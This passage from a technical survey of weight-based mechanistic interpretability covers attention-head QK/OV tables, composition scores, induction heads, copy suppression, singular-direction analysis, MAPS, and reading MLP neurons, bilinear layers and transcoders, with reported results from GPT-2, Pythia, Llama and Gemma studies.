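$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

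The QK table needs different inputs on its two sides. The hypothesis is that the query holds a prediction, and a predicted token appears in the stream as its unembedding vector. The researchers therefore used unembedding vectors for the queries and the first MLP layer's outputs for the keys:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest, meaning the predicted token matches its own earlier appearance better than it matches any other token in the vocabulary. Embeddings and unembeddings are the same in this model, so the head might simply match similar vectors. To test this, the researchers put the first MLP layer's outputs on both sides. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

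The OV result also held on real text. The researchers collected pairs of positions in web documents where the head's attention weight was above 10%, and computed the DLA of what the head moved between them. In 78.24% of these cases, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

They then removed everything the head does except the proposed mechanism:

1. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens showed the model was predicting most strongly there. They replaced the rest with averages.
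2. They projected what remained from each source token onto that token's unembedding vector, and kept it only if it lowered the token's score.

They measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after this ablation ($D_{\text{kept}}$), and compared it with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average ($D_{\text{removed}}$). The share of the head's effect that the mechanism preserves is

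$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The share rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most. It also depends on the measure, and is only 45% if we count the absolute change in loss at each token. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect under similar ablations, although none kept as much as head 10.7. Therefore, not all of the 76.9% should count as evidence for copy suppression.

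The ablation also kept the head's real attention weights for the tokens that passed the filter, so it tested the head's attention less strictly than its output. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the unembedding direction in each query, they preserved 25% of the effect. Adding related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. The QK table shows that a predicted token is enough to attract the head's attention, but real queries also contain something else that matters, which the researchers could not identify.

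Copy suppression explains behaviour that earlier studies found separately. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, head 10.7 lowers the score of the token that came next the first time, more than any other head in GPT-2 small does. When the researchers computed the same QK table for every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two clearest matches were among the three heads that worked most strongly against the right name on IOI.

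Suppression also explains part of the self-repair on IOI, since ablating the three name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference rose after this ablation. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the rise. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which seem to respond to something other than the unembedding direction of the missing name.

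### What the tables leave out

The tables include pairs of tokens that never occur together in real text, so measuring how often a head uses an entry requires running the model on real text.

Beyond the first layer, a head's input also includes the outputs of earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues measured the error from leaving out part of this input for head 10.7, on the examples where the head was most useful. When they computed the keys from only the first MLP layer's output for the token, the median attention weight on the most important source tokens fell by 0.09, which is large compared with an average weight of 0.21. The fall was 0.06 when they used the output of all the earlier layers, with attention limited to the token itself and the start of the text.

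Position adds further terms even in the first layer. GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_i$ to each token embedding $e_i$, and LayerNorm divides the sum by a scale $\sigma_i$. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write the raw score as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\, (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^{\top}(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

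where $W_{QK}$ has absorbed the fixed parts of LayerNorm and $b$ comes from the query's bias. The key's bias drops out because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and a table of tokens contains only the numerator of the first one, $e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j$.

This term explains part of how GPT-2 reassembles words that the tokenizer has split. In head 0.7, "iens" matches " sap" best, as in "sapiens", and "Jackson" matches "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms that involve only position favour nearby tokens, so the head tends to attend to a matching fragment nearby. From the table alone, the head would appear to attend to matching fragments equally at any distance. Kamoda and colleagues also trace the first layer's high attention to the first token of a text to the LayerNorm scale, which a table of tokens omits.

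Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score becomes $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens, so we need a separate QK table for each distance.

Even an exact QK table gives only raw scores, not attention weights, because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the tokens in the text. Suppose one source token has a score of 5 and ten others have scores of 0. The first token gets $e^5/(e^5 + 10)$, or 94% of the attention. Adding another token with a score of 8 reduces the first token's share to 5%, although its entry in the table is the same.

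### Automated readings of heads

People can inspect only a few heads this closely. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, automated the reading of OV tables with a method called MAPS. They start from a relation $R$, such as country to capital, and a list $D_R$ of word pairs $(s, t)$ that express it. A head's score for the relation is the share of pairs in which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the OV table raises most for $s$:

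$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top}_k(s)\,\big]$$

For most relations, $k$ was 10 in models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. The test for suppression instead uses the tokens that the table lowers most.

They computed scores for 20 relations in six models, then checked whether the heads behaved as predicted on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's score computed from its weights and the same score computed from its actual outputs was 0.85 for country to capital. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. A head's output can evidently change with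 context in ways the table doesn't capture.

They also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B. The table gives that model's accuracy on some of the tasks, with tasks based on other relations as a control:

| Relation | Intact model | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
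| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, then 90% |
| Year to next year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, then 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, then 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, then 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, then 88% |

The heads for capitals were very specific to their task, but those for comparatives also mattered for other tasks. In the Llama 3.1 models, removing a relation's heads often did less damage, though it still did more than both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. The damage shows that the tables pick out heads the model needs for a relation, but not that every head above the threshold takes part.

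MAPS recovered the name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 small, along with 25 similar heads that earlier studies had not reported. The weights of these 25 heads indicate that they can copy or suppress names, but they may never do so in IOI sentences, perhaps because they attend elsewhere. That would explain why path patching missed them.

A list of relations chosen in advance will miss functions that nobody thought of. Elhelo and Geva therefore also used each head's weights to choose which tokens to inspect. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings $W_{OV}$ stretches most, listed the five outputs that $W_{OV}$ raises most for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, with rates of 60–96% in middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the earliest and last layers. One head maps units of time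 to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "year" to "decade". In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

Early heads are harder to interpret this way because most of their output goes to later layers rather than straight to the unembedding, so tokens may not describe it well. On the input side, late heads are the harder ones to interpret because they read a mixture of everything before them. The first layer reads token embeddings directly, which is why Kamoda and colleagues could learn so much from its QK tables. MAPS doesn't use the QK circuit, and it can express only functions that map one token to another.

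### Splitting a head into directions

A single label is often too simple, since one head can do several jobs. Singular value decomposition splits its OV matrix into separate parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \omega_k\, o_k v_k^{\top}$$

For each $k$, the head measures how much of direction $v_k$ its input contains, multiplies that amount by $\omega_k$, and writes the result along $o_k$. The directions $v_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $o_k$. Multiplying $o_k$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens $o_k$ promotes. The decomposition needs no prompts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it to interpret CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

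*Traveling Words* (2023) reports such lists for GPT-2. No head in layer 0 gave an interpretable pattern, and only one did in layer 5. In layer 11, all but three heads did, including one for jobs and industries and one for gendered words. Elhelo and Geva found the same weakness in early layers.

The singular directions are not always well defined. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their directions within the plane they span and get an equally valid decomposition. If the values are close, a small change in the weights can thoroughly mix the directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids this by projecting the unembedding onto the whole subspace that a head uses instead of onto single directions. There are also only as many directions as the head has dimensions, so they can't separate all the features if the head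 handles more than that in superposition. It is also risky to read only the directions with the largest singular values. According to *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest singular values in trained transformers also differ clearly from those of random matrices, which suggests that they hold something the model has learned.

Interventions can show whether a direction matters. In *Beyond Components* (2025), scaling or swapping particular singular directions inside heads changed the gender of the pronoun the model predicted.

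Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, decomposed the QK matrix as well, into pairs of query and key directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k k_k^{\top}$$

A pair of directions adds to the attention score when the current token has a large component along $q_k$ and the source token has a large component along $k_k$, with matching signs. An automatic labeller described the top three directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, based on texts that activate them, and each description was scored on how well it predicted other activating texts. For the second pair in head 25 of layer 11, the query-side labels were about festivals and the key-side labels were about months, holidays and seasonal events. This head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween" and copies information about Halloween to "pumpkin".

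The labels for this pair scored 0.96 and 1.00, while random guessing would score 0.143. Cho and colleagues don't treat such scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because earlier work showed that automatic labellers also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The labels for many of the singular directions scored zero. Better evidence is that setting $\lambda_2$ to zero, with the rest of the head's weights left in place, weakened the attention from "pumpkin". Other directions in the same head have labels about places, so "Halloween head" would describe only part of what it can do.

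## Measuring connections between attention heads from weights

The name movers in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads in earlier layers change their queries. Wang and colleagues found this link by path patching. We can also look for it in the weights, by multiplying the matrix one head uses to write to the residual stream by the matrices a later head uses to read from it.

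### Virtual weights and composition scores

Suppose head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. When head 1 attends to a position whose vector is $x$, it writes a multiple of $W_{OV}^{1}x$, which head 2 can read through its query, key or value matrix. The connections between the two heads are the products

$$W_Q^{2}W_{OV}^{1}, \qquad W_K^{2}W_{OV}^{1}, \qquad W_V^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$$

Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights, because they connect two components in the way ordinary weights do, however many layers lie in between. When a later head uses an earlier head's output, the heads compose, in one of three ways:

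- In Q-composition, head 1 changes head 2's query, and so what head 2 looks for. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in this way.
- In K-composition, head 1 changes the key at some position, and so how well that position matches head 2's queries.
- In V-composition, head 1 changes the information that head 2 moves. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads mark the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads carry the mark to the last position.

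The composition score measures the strength of the connection. For Q-, K- and V-composition, in that order, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2\top} W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}, \qquad \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}, \qquad \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}$$

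The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms stops a head from scoring high just because its weights are large.

The score is easiest to understand when each matrix has rank one. Suppose head 1 reads direction $b$ and writes direction $a$, so that its matrix is $ab^{\top}$, and head 2 reads $d$ and writes $c$, so that its matrix is $cd^{\top}$. The product is $c\,(d^{\top}a)\,b^{\top}$, and the score is

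$$\frac{|d^{\top}a|\,\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = |\cos(a, d)|$$

This is 1 if head 2 reads exactly the direction that head 1 writes, and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are rarely exactly perpendicular, and their root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Random matrices of higher rank score about the same, so a score near 0.036 isn't evidence of a connection. Elhage and colleagues estimate this baseline by scoring random matrices of the same shapes as the real ones, then subtract it from the real scores. The range above the baseline can be narrow. If two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly, and head 2 reads exactly the 64 that head 1 writes, the score is only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125.

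Like the tables of tokens, a score shows only what the heads could do. For example, head 1 might write only at positions that head 2 never attends to.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues computed these scores for a model with two attention layers, 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each, and no MLP layers. Only K-composition stood out, and only between one head in the first layer and a few heads in the second. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears twice in a text and the tokenizer splits it into "Durs" and "ley":

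1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head attends to "Durs" and writes information about it into the stream.
2. The induction head computes its keys from the stream, so its key at this "ley" now describes the token before it, "Durs".
3. At the second "Durs", the induction head's query looks for keys that describe "Durs", and finds the one at the first "ley".
4. The head attends to "ley" and copies it, raising its score as the next token.

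A copying head in a one-layer model can only use general statistics about which tokens follow "Durs", whereas an induction head uses what followed "Durs" earlier in the same text. If "Durs" has not appeared earlier, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token, it adds the following term to the raw attention score between the current token $i$ and a source token $j$:

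$$t_i^{\top}\; W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} W_E\; t_{j-1}$$

The matrix in the middle compares the current token with the token before the source. For induction to work, this matrix has to match each token with itself, and the head's OV table has to copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both with the eigenvalue check they had used for copying in one-layer models. For all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly biased towards positive values. The researchers had picked these heads by their high K-composition scores, but the check isn't circular. The score measures only the size of a product, and a large product could also have had negative eigenvalues.

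They also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The mechanism suggested by the weights predicts this behaviour.

### The corrected figure

The composition scores that Elhage and colleagues first published were wrong. To save computing time, their software changed the order of the matrices in each product. This is safe for eigenvalues, as in the test for copying, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, take

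$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $AB$ is zero, while $BA$ equals $A$. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 0 and 1.

For K-composition, the researchers wanted the norm on the left, but the software could compute the one on the right instead:

$$\lVert W_Q^{2\top} W_K^{2} W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\rVert_F \qquad\qquad \lVert W_K^{2} W_O^{1} W_V^{1} W_Q^{2\top}\rVert_F$$

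The norm on the right is large if head 2's query uses the same kind of information that head 1 moves into head 2's keys. This is true of an induction head, because its query describes the current "Durs" and the previous-token head has moved a description of the earlier "Durs" into its keys. The error therefore made induction stand out and filtered out other kinds of composition.

In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This could help them match more than one token of context. The researchers had concluded from the original figure that most heads were not substantially involved in composition. The correction weakens that conclusion but does not change the account of induction, because the error affected only this figure.

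### Chains of value composition

When head 2 moves information that head 1 has already moved, the pair acts like one extra head, with attention pattern $A^{2}A^{1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that reads the token two places back. The two-layer model has 144 such pairs, and GPT-2 small has 9,504. Even if every pair has a low score, their combined effect might matter.

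Term-importance analysis tests this by limiting how many heads a piece of information can pass through:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention weights. Every later run uses these saved weights.
2. Run the model again and save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding contributes to the prediction. Every head has read nothing but embeddings, so each saved output has passed through exactly one head.
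3. Run the model again, adding the outputs saved in step 2 to the stream and saving the new outputs for the next run. The prediction now also includes paths through one head.
4. Repeat step 3 with the latest saved outputs. Each repetition allows paths through one more head.

The fall in prediction error from one run to the next measures the contribution of paths of that length. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference. Most of the heads' contribution came from paths through a single head, especially heads in the second layer.

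This result doesn't apply to Q- or K-composition, because the saved attention weights already include their effects. An induction head counts as a single head in this analysis, although where it attends depends on a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

### Narrow channels in larger models

GPT-2 small is a good test of composition scores because researchers already know from the IOI circuit that certain pairs of heads communicate. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

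For example, suppose each head uses 64 directions equally strongly, and head 2 reads exactly one of the directions that head 1 writes, while the others overlap only by chance. The shared direction could carry an important signal, but it raises the score only from 0.036 to about 0.039. Singular value decomposition splits head 1's OV matrix into 64 rank-one parts, which we can score separately against head 2. If one of the singular directions is the shared one, its part scores 0.125, while the others stay near 0.036.

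Merullo and colleagues used weights to measure the connections between the S-inhibition heads and name mover 9.9. One part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts, and the other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant part. Duplicate token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. The researchers call these connections communication channels.

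To test whether the model uses the channels, researchers zeroed one singular value at a time and measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, although head 7.3 had little effect. The result was clearer when they kept only one part of each S-inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the parts that composed most strongly, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts with the largest singular values. A particular later head therefore does not necessarily read the directions that an earlier head writes most strongly.

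The channels mostly carry a position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction, which removed any information about the names in the prompt. Moving one way along the direction made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second. Patching only the channels between pairs of nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. A single direction that other researchers had found by gradient descent did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%, but it required training on the task.

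The same channels affect another task, in which a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a new order, and leaves the model to name the missing one. With three objects, setting three of the channels to values chosen for the missing object's position in the list raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channels control which item the model picks. Because the researchers had to know the missing object's position to choose the values, it doesn't show that the edited model could solve the task by itself.

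Splitting the matrices did not help with every connection. For K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, no part stood out. Perhaps a head needs many directions to pass on the identity of any token.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to find circuits without running the model. Starting from the channel in S-inhibition head 7.9, they looked for heads that connect to it, and many heads of the IOI circuit stood out more clearly than with whole-matrix scores. They judged this by eye and had to know one part of the circuit already. Head 8.3 had the strongest connection to name mover 9.9 among the other heads, though no earlier study had linked it to copying. They could not tell its function from the weights. Tests on text suggested that it attends to plausible continuations, such as from "eating" back to "pork" but not from "drinking". Adding its output direction to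 the stream changed the name mover's attention only slightly and inconsistently.

### Finding the directions a head uses on a prompt

A composition score is the same for every prompt, but a head may use different directions on different inputs. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) therefore combine the weights with one forward pass. They decompose a head's QK matrix into pairs of query and key directions, as Cho and colleagues did, so that the raw attention score for two tokens becomes a sum of 64 terms, one per pair. They discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and treat the rest as the signal. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the last four would add up to −1, so only 6 and 3 would remain. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, often just two or three. Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly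 one direction and S-inhibition head 8.6 about six. Duplicate token head 3.0 used many, as we might expect of a head that checks whether two tokens are identical.

To trace a connection, they project the output of every earlier head onto the directions that remain and keep the heads that supply most of the signal. They then repeat this for each of those heads. When they started from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts, the most frequent connections included 69% of the heads in the known circuit, and 52% of the heads in those connections belonged to the known circuit. Some of the other heads may be real discoveries, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6.

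Franco and Crovella tested individual connections by subtracting the signal from the stream or adding a second copy. Nearly every subtraction lowered the logit difference, and adding a copy raised it. These edits were tiny, typically changing the vector's length by less than 1% when they altered only the later head's input. These are good causal checks, but the tracing covers only attention heads, and only cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one token.

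*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) extends the tracing to embeddings and MLP layers. Its method, ACC++, treats each component's output along each singular direction as a separate candidate. It then removes candidates, most important first, until the head's attention weight on the token falls below a threshold. A candidate counts only if it favours the chosen token over the others. On IOI, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 154 connections, down from 639 with the previous version of the method, and the average in Gemma-2 2B fell from 7,086 to 215. Most of the remaining signals used a single direction.

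Working on one prompt at a time also makes it easier to handle rotary position encoding, which prevented Merullo and colleagues from computing Q- and K-composition scores. Because the positions of both tokens are known, ACC++ can rotate the token vectors first and then use one QK matrix per head.

The circuits varied with the prompt, depending on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often with different signals. An automatic labeller found descriptions that fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. These descriptions, like the labels Cho and colleagues collected, are only weak evidence of meaning.

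### Language models as readers of weights

Language models can now do some of this analysis themselves. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small text models, each with 7.1 million parameters and four layers of six heads. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run the networks. In all 15 attempts, its list of copying heads included the induction head that Kundu had identified by running the model on repeated random characters. Without any hint in the prompt, Claude multiplied out the QK and OV matrices, compared composition scores with random baselines and used the term "K-composition". Elhage and colleagues had published this method, so Claude probably recalled it rather than reinventing it, but it applied the method correctly to networks it had never seen.

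Claude was much worse at working out what the networks had learned from. It answered "English" every time, although one network had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu was replicating an earlier experiment on similar networks, in which Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts.

Kundu also asked Claude to repair two small game-playing networks by editing their weights. One, with 4,547 weights, had to drive a car up a hill and always failed. After Claude changed 1.5% of the weights, it always succeeded. The other, with 4,996 weights, had to land a spacecraft but made it hover instead. The best edit raised its success rate from 0% to 85.6%. In both cases, Claude wrote a well-known control rule into the network and overrode the original computation, so the edits don't show that Claude understood that computation.

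Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters, which Claude Opus 5.5 had to read as plain text without tools. Claude correctly found that one network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by the dataset's usual order and was wrong about every pair it interpreted.

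## Reading MLP layers and learned features from weights

MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, but composition scores between heads leave them out. We can read a single neuron much as we read a head, by comparing its weights with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Connecting neurons into a circuit is harder because each one applies a non-linear function to its input.

### The tokens a neuron reads and writes

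Neuron $n$ has an input vector $r_n$, its row of $W_{\text{in}}$, and an output vector $w_n$, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Two products turn these into lists with one entry per token:

$$W_E^{\top} r_n, \qquad W_U\, w_n$$

The first list shows how strongly each token's embedding excites the neuron. The second shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score when it fires. A neuron that links landmarks to cities might have "Eiffel" and "Louvre" near the top of its first list and "Paris" near the top of its second.

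In a gated MLP layer, each neuron has another input vector, $g_n$, and its activation is

$$a_n = \phi(g_n^{\top} x)\,(r_n^{\top} x)$$

Here $g_n$ mostly determines whether the neuron fires and $r_n$ determines the sign of its activation, so the same neuron can promote a word on one input and suppress it on another.

This way of reading neurons goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which compared an MLP layer to a memory. Each input vector is a key that matches certain texts, and each output vector is the value that the layer adds when its key matches. Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training texts that activated each key most. Human experts found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers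 they were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

The researchers found the keys' patterns by running the model, but they read the values from the weights. They multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the text that activated the key most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. The match rate rose to 3.5% in later layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The values in these later layers carry information about the next word, but a neuron's top token is usually not the word that follows. Hundreds of neurons also fire at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

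Many neurons are polysemantic, so one list can mix several unrelated groups of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the groups without running the model. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors $w$ and looks for a direction $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

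Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. The method therefore looks for directions that affect only a few tokens, and the cosine term keeps those directions close to the original weights. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times per vector.

To test each direction, a language model described it and wrote texts that matched the description. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the neuron fired more on matching texts than on neutral ones for 46–71% of the directions, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for random descriptions. A simpler method, which took the top tokens from the neuron's list, masked them and took the next ones, did no better than chance in Gemma. ROTATE's directions come only from weights, but the language model that described them also saw texts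 that activated them, so the scores don't show how well a neuron could be described from its weights alone.

Separating a neuron into directions may not always be necessary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared plain neurons with learned features on a standard set of tests. In one test, a classifier predicted properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few activations. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.827 and sparse autoencoders 0.846. But a model with random weights scored 0.798, so this test hardly separates good features from bad ones. The tests also used activations rather than weights, so they support neurons as units of analysis but don't show that a neuron's weights are readable.

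### Why the middle layers are harder

As with attention heads, the input list is most useful in the first layer, which reads mostly token embeddings, and the output list in the last layer, which writes directly to the unembedding. In the middle layers, neither list is a good description of what a neuron usually does. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not use the same space as the unembedding, which would explain why those layers' values matched the next word so rarely.

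To read a middle neuron, we could trace its input back through earlier neurons. The product of one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector is a virtual weight, just as it is for two heads. But we can't continue the chain through a neuron by multiplying matrices, because of the activation function. Suppose a neuron receives inputs $a$ and $b$ and computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

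| $a$ | $b$ | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights from $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but $a$ has no effect unless $b$ is also present, so no single number describes the connection from $a$ to the neuron's output. For an attention head, we could avoid a similar problem by fixing the attention weights. But an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and a different set of them fires on each input.

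### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the activation function, so each neuron just multiplies two dot products. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that the layer's output along any chosen direction is then

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i^{\top} x)^2$$

The matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights and the chosen direction, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This matrix describes the layer exactly on every input, unlike a product of ordinary MLP matrices.

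They used it to find a small circuit in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation, as in a sentence that says something is not bad. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). If $s$ is the amount of negative sentiment in the input and $n$ is the amount of negation, two such terms can compute their product:

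$$s\,n = \tfrac14 (s+n)^2 - \tfrac14 (s-n)^2$$

The squares cancel when only one of the two is present, but when both are present, the first square is larger and the feature activates. The two real eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature was active. Across three bilinear models, the correlation on active inputs was above 0.75 for most features.

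The method still needs a meaningful output direction to start from, and Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on text. It also applies only to models with bilinear layers, which reach a slightly worse loss than the usual gated layers when trained on the same amount of data.

### Transcoders

For an ordinary model, we can replace the MLP layer with an easier one after training. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

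$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Each unit is a feature. Its encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines when it activates, and it writes its decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to the stream.

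Suppose feature $i$ belongs to an early layer's transcoder and has decoder vector $d_i$. It adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A later feature $j$, with encoder vector $e_j$, takes the dot product of $e_j$ with the stream, so feature $i$ directly contributes

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i^{\top} e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

to the input of feature $j$, if we hold the normalisation scale fixed. The fixed part is a virtual weight between the two features.

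Sparse autoencoders don't give such a simple product. They decompose the vectors before and after an MLP layer but leave the layer in place, so the connection between a feature before the layer and one after it changes with the input. Each transcoder feature spans the whole layer, from input to output, and the only non-linear step determines that feature's activation.

An attention head lets position $s$ contribute $A_{ts}\, e_j^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_s$ to feature $j$ at position $t$. Like DLA, this calculation takes the attention weights as given.

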